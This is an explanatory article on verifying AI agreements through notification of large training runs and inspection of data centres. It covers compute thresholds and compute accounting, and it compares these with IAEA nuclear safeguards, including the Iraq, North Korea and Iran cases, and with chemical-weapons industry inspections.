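# Notification of large AI training runs and inspection of data centres as means of verification

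## What notification and inspection can establish

Notification and inspection are ways of checking that governments and companies keep to an agreement or a law. A party with a duty of notification must report an activity by a set time, often before it begins. A party that accepts inspection lets outsiders into the places where the activity happens, so that they can compare what they find with what the party has reported. Arms-control treaties have relied on both for decades. Since about 2023, lawmakers and researchers have worked on versions for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where the activity is training large models and the places are data centres.

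Such checking is generally called verification. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, take it to mean that nations can detect non-compliance, and they want to detect it before a violator has gained any meaningful advantage. How early anyone can detect a forbidden training run depends on what the run physically consists of.

### Training runs, chips and clusters

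The AI models behind today's chatbots are very large collections of numbers called parameters. Training sets their values. Computers pass text through the model as tokens, which are words or parts of words, measure the error in the model's predictions, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error in later predictions. A training run is the whole computation that produces a model in this way or substantially improves an existing one. Most of that computation has traditionally gone into pre-training on a large, general body of data, after which developers refine the model in smaller rounds. Running the finished model to answer users' requests is called inference and is separate from training.

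Training consists mostly of multiplications and additions, each of which is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Developers buy specialised AI chips that perform huge numbers of these operations in parallel. NVIDIA's H100, which researchers often use as a unit for comparing other chips, has a peak speed close to 10^15 FLOP per second. At a realistic 40% of that speed, a single H100 would need nearly 8,000 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, so developers network thousands of chips into a cluster that can work on one run. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, Meta used 16,384 H100s for its model Llama 3.1 405B, and xAI had 100,000 in one cluster in Memphis by July 2024.

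A cluster is equipment housed in a data centre, and one data centre may hold several clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats an undeclared cluster inside a known data centre as a separate problem from a data centre that nobody knows about.

FLOP and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) are easily confused. FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP/s measures its speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the amount of computation to the distance a car has travelled. Legal thresholds for training runs are set in FLOP, and thresholds for clusters are usually set in FLOP/s.

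### The arithmetic of training compute

The total number of operations in a training run is its training compute, C. Someone who knows the model's design can estimate it with a short formula:

C ≈ 6ND

Training a model takes about 6ND operations (FLOP), where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about four more. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues compared that figure with a fuller calculation that allows for the very long texts in part of the training, and got 4.06×10^25, a difference of about 6%. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, N is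 the number of active parameters.

Someone who knows the hardware, and nothing about the model, can reach the same quantity by another route: the number of chips, times the peak speed of each, times the running time, times the utilisation. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. For language models it typically lies between 20% and 60%, because chips spend time waiting for data and for the results of earlier steps. Take a cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, at 40% utilisation:

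100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4×10^19 FLOP per second

At that speed, the cluster reaches the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 3 days and the 2023 US reporting rule's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. In mid-2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP, which would take the same cluster about 145 days. The group also finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

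These durations constrain anyone drafting a notification rule. If a developer must give notice within two weeks of starting a run, a cluster of this size will have passed 10^25 FLOP eleven days before the deadline.

Neither route gives an exact answer, and Erben and colleagues report that the two can differ by up to a factor of two. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept any method whose result is, in the provider's best judgement, within 30%. Deciding what to count is harder. The Commission includes the computation that generates a developer's private synthetic training data, even for samples the developer later discards. It excludes failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learns. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, would count only pre-training,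 because developers and their customers fine-tune the same model repeatedly and would otherwise have to report every time. Two honest developers could therefore report quite different totals for identical work, so regulators need a settled definition before they can accuse anyone of giving a false figure.

### Why compute became the thing to declare

Most people who want rules on AI are worried about dangerous models rather than the amount of compute used to train them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) write that an agreement would ideally ban dangerous development directly, but that people understand the dangers too poorly for anyone to verify such a ban. They use large training runs as a proxy instead. The proxy has some basis, since models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. It can also be applied before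 training starts, because companies plan expensive runs in detail and, as Heim points out, can estimate the compute in advance, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists.

The other attraction is that chips are physical objects that people can count, unlike data and algorithms, which anyone can copy. A large cluster also needs a building, a power supply and a cooling plant. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, adds that a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so a regime would need the cooperation of relatively few firms. Outsiders already estimate the computing capacity of some data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI's Ben Cottier estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's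 largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Critics doubt that the amount of computation used in training tracks danger well enough. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists ways to get a leading model while staying under a threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones, and using more compute at inference. None of the threshold regimes it surveys imposes any duties on inference.

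Defenders mostly concede these points and propose a more limited role for the threshold. Heim wants it only as a first trigger for closer scrutiny, and Erben and colleagues would use it to pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models at any time. That seems the right defence, but it doesn't settle where to set the threshold. Epoch AI expects a large number of models to exceed a fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it. But as algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach the same level of ability, so a regulator that wants to catch models at that level would have to lower the threshold and monitor smaller and smaller clusters. Compute's main advantage as a measure is that other people can check it, and this becomes harder as the threshold falls.

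### From obligation to consequence

A verification regime has five steps: an obligation, a declaration, a check, a finding and a consequence. For example, a treaty might oblige its members to register every large cluster and give two weeks' notice of any training run above 10^26 FLOP. Members would then make these declarations, inspectors would check them and reach a finding, and someone would act on it.

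A notification concerns one event, such as a run of about 10^26 FLOP that will start on 1 March. A declaration is a formal statement of what a party has or does (these clusters, at these addresses, with this many chips), and others may check it. The two are much more useful together. The 100,000-chip cluster described above can perform about 1.3×10^27 FLOP in a year. If its operator has given notice of one run of 10^26 FLOP, that run accounts for about one month of the cluster's capacity, and an inspector who knows the cluster's size can ask what it did for the other eleven. The answer may well be inference or research. The inspector can ask only because the operator declared the cluster. Comparing possible work with declared work in this way is called compute accounting, and it is the basis of most proposals for verifying AI.

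Findings are often ambiguous. Baker and colleagues suggest responding in steps, starting with a request for clarification, moving to focused investigations and more intrusive checks, and ending with a temporary pause of the cluster or partial penalties. They also note that an agreement can define refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. There is less technical literature on enforcement after that point. Baker and colleagues largely leave it aside, and so do Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), whose analysis in *How to Catch a GPU* ends at detection.

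### Correct and complete

An inspector has to find out whether a declaration is correct, meaning that what the party declared is true, and whether it is complete, meaning that the party declared everything it should have. A developer that performs a training run of 2×10^26 FLOP and reports it as 9×10^25 has made an incorrect declaration. If the developer reports that run accurately but omits another that it should have declared, the declaration is correct but incomplete.

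Notification alone does not verify what a developer reports, because the claim comes from the party with the most to gain from distorting it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board writes that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. Notification does give officials time to prepare, and it commits the developer to a specific statement that inspectors can later disprove if it is false.

Correctness is the easier of the two to test, because the inspector knows where to go and what to ask about. A regulator can start without visiting the site, by comparing the estimate from 6ND with the estimate from the hardware. Erben and colleagues would treat a tenfold gap as evidence of non-compliance. But a developer who carefully invents both sets of inputs will pass that test, so someone will eventually need access to the machines or to the records of a third party such as a cloud provider.

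Checking that declarations are complete requires a search for undeclared activity. Baker and colleagues distinguish undeclared work on known clusters, which compute accounting can expose, from clusters that are themselves unknown. For unknown clusters, Koopmanschap and Barten put the rough limit of reliable detection at 10,000 H100s or their equivalent, drawing about 10 megawatts, assuming nobody is trying to hide them. This estimate rests on a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. If the estimate is right, a hidden cluster of that size would be a practical way to break a rule set at 10^25 FLOP, which it would reach in 29 days at 40% utilisation. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take about 290 days, far longer than the two to four months that leading runs usually last.

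A violator will look for the weakest check, so strict inspection of declared sites adds little if undeclared ones are easy to run.

### What to give notice of, and what to look at

Laws and proposals variously call for notification of a planned run, a finished run, a cluster, or the release of a model. For planned runs, it is difficult to choose when developers should give notice. According to Erben and colleagues, a developer has only an approximate idea of the model's size three to twelve months ahead, while it plans the infrastructure. By the last days or weeks before the start, it has fixed the configuration and committed the chips. Erben and colleagues recommend notice at that stage, when the estimate is good and the main expense still lies ahead, but this leaves regulators little time to react. Advance notice also depends on a run having a definite start, which becomes doubtful if developers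 move to updating their models continuously.

Notification after a training run ends can give the exact amount of compute used, but it comes too late to prevent anything. Notification of a computing cluster comes early and concerns hardware that stays in one place, though the owner may use it for purposes unrelated to training. Notification of a model's release is the easiest to enforce because the product is public, but it misses every model that a company or government keeps for its own use.

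Inspectors likewise can look at four things, and each supports different conclusions.

| What the inspector sees | What it can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The building | A rough ceiling on computing capacity, from power supply and cooling | Which chips are inside, and what they are doing |
| The chips | Their number, type and networking, and so the cluster's peak speed | How long they ran, and on what |
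| The logs | Running time and utilisation, and so the operations performed | Whether the operator has altered the logs |
| The model | Its size and, through testing, its abilities | Whether it came from the declared run, and whether other models exist |

Wasil and colleagues doubt that visiting a data centre would reveal a forbidden training run unless the chips keep activity logs. They would also inspect the developer itself, with staff interviews, audits of training records and possibly code review. Inspections further down the table expose more valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues judge the location and size of a cluster to be much less sensitive than its use, because a full account of its use would contain the model's weights and the developer's algorithms, which a competitor or hostile state would most like to steal.

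### Four questions for any regime

Regimes described in very similar terms can differ greatly in what they let anyone find out. Four questions show how they differ.

1. What must the party declare? A duty to describe every large cluster gives inspectors a basis for completeness. A duty to report single runs gives them only the runs that the party chose to report.
2. Who gets in? The inspectors may work for the host's own government, a rival government, an international body, or a private evaluator that the company invited. Some may make only routine inspections, which are planned or random visits to declared sites. Others may also make challenge inspections, at short notice and at any site where another party suspects a violation.
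3. How does the regime protect secrets? Under managed access, the host may cover or withhold unrelated material as long as the inspectors can still answer their question. Hosts who fear theft will refuse entry without some such rule, and a loose one lets them hide a violation behind the same screen.
4. What follows a violation? The answer covers who decides that one has occurred, how long the decision takes, and whether the penalty outweighs what the violator gained. With a cluster that can finish a forbidden run in a month, a procedure that takes a year leaves the violator with a finished model.

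## Nuclear safeguards: declarations checked by inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, five states may keep nuclear weapons: the US, Russia, China, France and the UK. The treaty's other members promise not to build them, and they accept IAEA checks, known as safeguards, on their civilian nuclear programmes.

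People who design verification for AI borrow heavily from nuclear safeguards. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, with James McKeon, 2026) argues that they often confuse safeguards with arms-control verification. The IAEA inspects a single state to establish that its civilian nuclear programme really is civilian, whereas arms-control treaties, such as those between the US and Russia, let rivals check that each is keeping to the agreed limits on its weapons. This section covers IAEA safeguards.

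### How the standard agreement works

Each state signs its own safeguards agreement with the IAEA, based on a model text that the agency's board approved in 1971. That text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153, defines the objective as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". Diversion means taking material out of peaceful use, whether for weapons or for unknown purposes.

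The procedure runs as follows.

1. The state declares its nuclear material. Its initial report is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect, and covers everything except material still in mining and ore processing.
2. Plant operators keep books. The agency divides each plant into zones, called material balance areas, and operators record whatever enters or leaves each one. The state passes on these changes every month.
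3. Inspectors audit the books against the state's reports. They also make their own measurements and take duplicate samples for analysis.
4. Between visits, seals and cameras stand in for the inspectors. A broken seal shows that someone may have opened a container.
5. The agency draws up a balance for each zone and tells the state what it has concluded.

The balance is simple arithmetic:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

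If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg, its books should show 90 kg. If inspectors measure 89.5 kg, half a kilogram is unaccounted for. It may have stuck to the pipes, the scales may be slightly off, or someone may have taken it. The agency therefore reports the discrepancy with its margin of error. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a 1% error is 80 kg, ten times the amount of plutonium that the agency sets out to detect.

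The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022 edition) lists other ways an operator could deceive inspectors, including overstating shipments, using dummy fuel assemblies, and borrowing material from another plant during the inspection. Seals and cameras are especially useful against borrowing, because a measurement shows only what was in the building that day.

The host state keeps a good deal of control. It can object to individual inspectors and send its own people to accompany those it accepts. Routine inspectors may enter only "strategic points" agreed in advance. They normally give a week's notice, or 24 hours for most plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, though the agency may make some routine visits unannounced. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs. If the state considers a plant's design especially sensitive, inspectors read the documents on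 the state's premises and leave them there.

### Significant quantities and timely detection

A "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of material with which the agency cannot exclude that someone could make a nuclear explosive. "Timely" depends on the conversion time, which is how long a well-prepared state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The *Glossary* gives these figures:

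| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a pure compound, 1–3 months in used reactor fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same as for plutonium |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months |

The agency then plans its visits so that nobody could divert a significant quantity and finish converting it before the next check. For highly enriched uranium, its guidelines call for monthly verification. The agency can relax this schedule, and according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, longer detection times may be acceptable in a state where it has concluded there is no undeclared material or activity.

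Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the significant quantity is not the least material a bomb needs, although people often read it that way. Moore also notes that the US Department of Energy works with 4 kg of plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. Any change is a political fight among the member states, because adopting 4 kg would require the agency to inspect about twice as often, and Moore describes it as chronically underfunded. The uranium figures have stayed the same since the first *Glossary* in 1980, although a state might be able to build a weapon with less.

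### Notice of a new plant

Inspectors have to understand a plant before nuclear material arrives and accounting starts. States must therefore give the agency design information on each plant: its location, purpose, capacity and layout, the path that material will take through it, and the operator's accounting methods. The agency uses this information to decide where to measure and where to put cameras, and it may send inspectors to check that the plant matches the description. This duty is the closest in the agreement to giving notice of a training run, because the state has to report an activity before it begins.

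INFCIRC/153 calls for information about a new plant "as early as possible" and leaves the deadline to Code 3.1 of a more detailed document. That deadline used to be 180 days before nuclear material entered the plant. Since reactors and enrichment plants take years to build, a state could lawfully build most of one in secret. In 1992 the board approved modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to report a new plant as soon as it decides to build it or authorises construction, whichever comes first.

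The modified rule gave the agency years to follow construction and plan its equipment. It also made secret construction itself a violation, so a satellite image of an unreported enrichment plant being built is evidence of a breach. Under the old rule, building the plant without telling the agency might have been legal as long as no uranium was due within six months.

When an opposition group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, Iran replied that the 180-day rule did not yet require it to declare the plant. Iran accepted the modified code in 2003, announced in 2007 that it was returning to the 180-day rule, and in 2009 acknowledged another hidden plant, at Fordow. The agency holds that no state can drop the modified code on its own.

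A law that requires notice shortly before a training run starts resembles the old Code 3.1, with days or weeks in place of the 180 days. An AI rule based on the modified code would require notice when a company decides to build the cluster. Regulators would get much more warning, and an undeclared data centre would be a violation even if nobody had trained anything in it. But regulators can't infer much about what a cluster will produce from its design, as they can with a nuclear plant. Once the cluster exists, its owner can also start new training runs without building anything, so regulators would still want notice of each run.

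INFCIRC/153 also requires notice of single events. A state that plans to export more than one "effective kilogram" of material (for plutonium, one kilogram) must normally notify the agency at least two weeks before the shipment is prepared. Inspectors can then identify, measure and seal the material, but they may not delay the transfer. Drafters of AI rules have to decide whether to limit regulators in the same way, since a regulator that learns of a worrying training run two weeks ahead can do little about it unless another law allows it to intervene.

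### Iraq and the search for what nobody declared

Before 1991, Iraq had a standard safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly visited its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider rights in Iraq, and they uncovered a large secret weapons programme. Iraq had been enriching uranium with electromagnetic separators at sites it had never declared. It had also done some of the secret research at Tuwaitha, in buildings that were not on the inspectors' route.

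The routine inspectors had largely done what the agreement allowed. They went to the strategic points and checked the declared material against the accounting records, and most of it was where Iraq said it was. The agency's legal remit already covered all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, declared or not, but it had few practical means of looking for anything undeclared. INFCIRC/153 allows "special inspections" at other locations when the agency considers its information inadequate, but these need the state's agreement, and before 1991 the agency had not used them to look for undeclared sites.

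In 1993 the agency began Programme 93+2, a reform intended to let it verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. Some of the new measures fitted within the existing agreements, but others needed further consent from states. In 1997 the board approved a model agreement for giving that consent, the Additional Protocol.

A state that accepts the protocol declares much more, including uranium mines, research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, workshops that make centrifuge parts, exports of specialised equipment, every building on a nuclear site, and the state's plans for the next ten years. The agency can check these declarations for inconsistencies, such as a factory making more centrifuge parts than the declared plants could use. Wasil and colleagues note that the agency also routinely uses satellite images to assess what states have reported and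 to plan inspections.

The protocol also created "complementary access", which lets inspectors go beyond the strategic points, usually at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' for a building on a site where they are already working. They can wipe surfaces for dust, and a few particles of enriched uranium may reveal work that ended years before. The host state may protect sensitive equipment through managed access. Inspectors still cannot go wherever they choose, since their rights depend on the type of location and the state can offer alternatives at some of them.

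In return for bringing the protocol into force, a state can get fewer routine inspections at certain plants. Before reducing them, the agency must find no sign of diversion or of undeclared material and draw what it calls the "broader conclusion", that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful activities. It first drew this conclusion for a state in 1999. Fewer inspections are needed because a state with no hidden facilities would have trouble converting any material it diverted. An AI agreement could similarly offer fewer routine checks to data-centre operators who let inspectors look more widely.

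The protocol is voluntary, however, and the states that worry inspectors most have the least reason to accept it. Iran signed it in 2003 and applied it for two periods but never ratified it.

### When a state refuses

North Korea challenged the special inspection almost at once. In 1992 it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Inspectors took samples at its Yongbyon complex, and the chemistry suggested it had done so several times. American satellite images also showed two sites that looked like hidden stores of nuclear waste. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, calling them military sites, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT.

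The matter then passes from inspectors to governments on the agency's Board of Governors, which now has 35 member states. The board can declare that an action is "essential and urgent" and call on the state to take it without delay, even while a dispute about the agreement is pending. If the state still refuses, INFCIRC/153 allows the board to act on a finding that the agency "is not able to verify" that there has been no diversion, without proof that the state diverted anything. The state cannot take that finding to arbitration. Baker and colleagues would apply this to AI by letting inspectors presume that a party which refuses to cooperate has something to hide.

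The board can then report the state to the Security Council and, under the agency's statute, cut off technical help or suspend the state's membership privileges. Only the Security Council can impose binding sanctions or authorise force, and any of its five permanent members can veto either.

In April 1993 the board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred it to the council. In May the council passed a resolution that called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. The US negotiated a freeze of the reactor programme in 1994, but the freeze collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The special inspection never took place. Detection worked well, since a handful of samples exposed a false declaration within months, but the governments that received the finding could not agree on measures strong enough to make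 North Korea comply.

The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in 2006. After several rounds of sanctions, a 2015 deal limited Iran's uranium enrichment and gave inspectors unusually wide access. The US left the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually withdrew the extra access. On 12 June 2025 the board again found Iran in breach of its obligations.

On the same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the US later joined in. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran had, in a sense, given notice, but without an inspection the agency learned almost nothing from it.

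The uranium is a bigger worry. Before the strikes Iran had 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). At 60%, that contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The conversion time for pure compounds of highly enriched uranium is one to three weeks. Inspectors should check such material monthly, but by November 2026 they had not verified Iran's for 17 months. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the US, Britain, France and Germany told the board that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" about the stockpile. This means the unbroken record of measurements, seals and camera footage that lets an inspector trust an old figure. New cameras cannot fill a gap in that record, so inspectors have to find the material and measure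 it again. Anything they fail to find could be under rubble or in another building.

Diplomacy has so far not restored access. A second war began in February 2026. In June, after the two sides had signed a memorandum on ending it, Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, expected inspections to go ahead. In October he returned to the Security Council, and Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) quotes him calling access "Iran's legal obligation". In the quarter before the November board meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

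Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while the US president threatens to bomb the same sites again. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), by the state broadcaster PressTV, reports that Iran's ambassador told the board that blaming Iran for the disruption blames the victim. PressTV's *Iran's nuclear chief* (2026) reports that on 29 November the nuclear chief ruled out inspections of sites under threat or attack while the IAEA declines to condemn the strikes. Iran has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and has asked the agency to keep what it learns confidential.

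These objections are self-serving, but the fear behind them is reasonable, because a host that expects an attack will see an inspector's report as a list of targets. INFCIRC/153 lets a state limit access in unusual circumstances, but it then obliges the state and the agency to promptly arrange another way for the agency to do its work. An open-ended refusal is therefore hard to reconcile with the text. The agency has proposed gradual steps towards such an arrangement.

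By late 2026 the remaining means of pressure on Iran looked weak. Bombing had destroyed or badly damaged its known enrichment plants, and had also ended the monitoring that showed where its uranium was. The UN sanctions lifted under the 2015 deal returned in September 2025, but inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites.

### Plutonium and chips

Compute accounting adapts the nuclear material balance, but it is weaker because computing time leaves no stock to measure afterwards. An inspector who arrives late can still weigh plutonium, which stays where it is until someone moves it. If nobody kept records of a cluster's activity in March, counting its chips in April will not reveal what it did.

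The margin of error is also much wider. The 100,000-chip cluster from the previous section performs about 1.3×10^27 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. If its operator claims that utilisation was only 30%, which is believable, this leaves about 3×10^26 FLOP undeclared, enough for three training runs at the 10^26 threshold. Inspectors would need their own evidence of utilisation, perhaps from sensors that serve the same purpose as the IAEA's seals and cameras. Baker and colleagues list such devices among the technologies that still need to be developed.

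Training runs are also harder to verify because their traces are easier to remove or hide. Enrichment leaves particles on walls and clothing, and reprocessing leaves waste whose chemistry can contradict a declaration, as it did in North Korea. A training run leaves a model and some logs, and the developer can delete the logs and copy the model to a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors also cannot be sure they have collected every copy of a model, whereas a state can hand back diverted plutonium.

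Few civilian activities need uranium enriched to 60%, so its presence alone gives inspectors reason to question its purpose, whereas a warehouse full of AI chips is normal for a business.

Nuclear thresholds are also more stable than AI thresholds would be. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and the designer's skill, and the IAEA has been able to keep its uranium figures since 1980. An AI agency would have to revise its "significant quantity" every year or two because algorithms keep improving, and Moore's account of the fight over 8 kg suggests that member states would contest the revisions. The AI agency would also have to check at least monthly, because the cluster above can perform 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, about the shortest conversion time for plutonium in used fuel.

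Those who still find the comparison useful have good answers to some of these objections. Wasil and colleagues point out that computation leaves traces while it is running. Infrared sensors can detect the heat from a data centre, and its total energy use gives a rough estimate of the operations performed. They concede that the estimate may expose only large violations, and that a state could hide the heat by building its data centre inside a power station or pumping the heat into a lake.

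Nuclear safeguards also face a dual-use problem. An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can make bomb material with the same centrifuges. Inspectors learn the plant's capacity and monitor what goes in and comes out, which is fairly close to what compute accounting attempts. The analogy is more helpful because chips resemble centrifuges more than they resemble plutonium, though centrifuges, unlike chips, produce a material that inspectors can sample.

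Panda and McKeon defend the political part of the comparison. They think the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and that good technical work on AI will meet the same obstacles when someone has to turn it into an agreement and a lasting institution. The nuclear record is useful for that stage even if chips and plutonium have little in common. The history of Code 3.1 supports their view, since Iran's dispute with the agency was about the date when a duty to report began and needed no new measuring technique to resolve.

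Politically, though, the IAEA is an awkward model for AI. Most of the world's large AI clusters are in the US and China, and the NPT obliges neither to accept safeguards. Like the other three nuclear-weapon states, they have voluntarily offered the agency a list of civilian facilities, from which it chooses some to inspect. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency's conclusion for these five states covers only material "in selected facilities". An AI agreement would have to start with the US and China, and neither has ever let the IAEA look for undeclared material across its whole territory.

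## Chemical and biological weapons: one inspection regime adopted, one rejected

The US and China have both opened a large private industry, chemicals, to international inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, binds its 193 members on equal terms, with no exempt group like the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that they comply. It does much of its work at commercial plants that make products such as pesticides, dyes and plastics. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* calls this industry verification "a cornerstone of the Convention".

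Diplomats tried to negotiate a similar inspection regime for biological weapons and failed. The US rejected the draft in 2001, after six years of talks. It argued that inspections would expose secrets without catching cheats, although it had accepted much the same risk with chemical weapons inspections four years earlier.

### Which chemicals, and how much

The treaty defines a chemical weapon broadly, as any toxic chemical made or used to harm people through its toxicity. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) applies the definition to epibatidine, a frog toxin that is not on any of the treaty's lists. Five European governments say epibatidine killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

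Because inspectors need something narrower to work with, the *Chemical Weapons Convention* (OPCW) sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. A fourth category covers large plants that make none of the listed chemicals but might be able to switch to them.

| Category | Examples | Must declare | Liable to inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
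| Schedule 1: little or no peaceful use | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | A few permitted facilities; each state may hold one tonne in total | All declared facilities |
| Schedule 2: significant risk, no large-scale commercial production | BZ (an incapacitating agent), amiton, many precursors | Above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3: may have large-scale commercial uses | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Above 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes |
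| Other organic chemicals | Unlisted products of large plants | Above 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Above 200 tonnes |

An AI agreement could likewise separate its ban from its threshold, forbidding certain kinds of development at any scale and using training compute only to decide who must declare and whom inspectors visit. A developer who built a forbidden model just under the threshold would still be in breach, although inspectors would be less likely to find out. Having separate thresholds for declaration and inspection is also worth copying. A phosgene plant must start reporting at 30 tonnes, long before it can be inspected, so the OPCW can track its growth.

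The lists change slowly. An amendment can take about a year to pass through the director-general, the OPCW's Executive Council and the member states and come into force, even without objections. Attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, and the addition of the Novichok family to Schedule 1 took effect 27 months later, in June 2020. At the growth rate Epoch AI reports, the compute used to train leading models would increase more than 35-fold in that time.

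### Declaring last year and next year

Companies, universities and government laboratories send their figures to a national authority, which compiles the state's declaration. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* gives the timetable. Figures for the past year are due within 90 days of its end. Plans for the coming year are due before it begins, 90 days ahead for Schedule 1 chemicals and 60 days ahead for Schedules 2 and 3.

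A plan for a Schedule 2 plant gives the expected quantity, the period of production and the purpose. If the company later decides to make more, the state must declare the extra activity at least five days before it starts. An AI rule could similarly require a yearly plan of training runs and short notice of any additions. For Schedule 3 chemicals, states need to declare only broad ranges, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, from which a competitor can learn little. Developers could report compute in bands for the same reason.

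Many states file their declarations late. According to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), 90 states with something to declare had reported on 2024 by the end of March 2026, and 21 of them had missed the deadline. Kuwait's report arrived almost a year late. States were more punctual with their plans for 2026. Three of 24 were late for Schedule 1 and two of 37 for the other schedules, by five weeks at most. A five-week delay does little harm in a yearly cycle, but it would be long enough for a large cluster to pass 10^26 FLOP in an AI training run.

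### A routine inspection

The OPCW chooses which Schedule 2 sites to inspect by risk, considering how toxic the chemicals are, how much the plant stores and how easily it could switch to making weapons. It varies the timing so plants can't predict visits. For Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals, a computer draws sites at random, with weights for geography and for what the OPCW knows about each plant.

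A Schedule 2, Schedule 3 or unlisted site receives at most two routine inspections a year. For Schedule 3 and unlisted sites combined, a state receives at most 20 inspections a year, or three plus 5% of its declared sites if that is lower. The cap is therefore eight inspections for a state with 100 sites and 20 for a state with 1,000. At those limits, a site in the second state is a quarter as likely to be inspected. Under a similar cap for AI, clusters in the US and China would be the least likely to be inspected.

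The host gets 48 hours' notice at a Schedule 2 site and 120 hours' at the others. Staff brief the inspectors for up to three hours on the plant's layout, activities and safety rules. The team then follows the chemicals from the stores, along the feed pipes, to the outside of the reaction vessels, and also inspects the control equipment and waste treatment. Inspectors can check the production records at a Schedule 2 plant, but at the others they see records only if the host agrees that this would help.

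The host's representatives may observe the whole inspection. They sit in on interviews and may object to a question as irrelevant, though the inspectors can note a refusal in their report. The host takes the photographs that inspectors ask for, and both sides keep a copy. Plant staff normally draw any samples while the inspectors watch, and the team analyses them on site where possible. The team mainly looks for Schedule 1 chemicals, which should not be there, and for production that doesn't match the declaration. A Schedule 2 inspection may last up to 96 hours, and the others up to 24.

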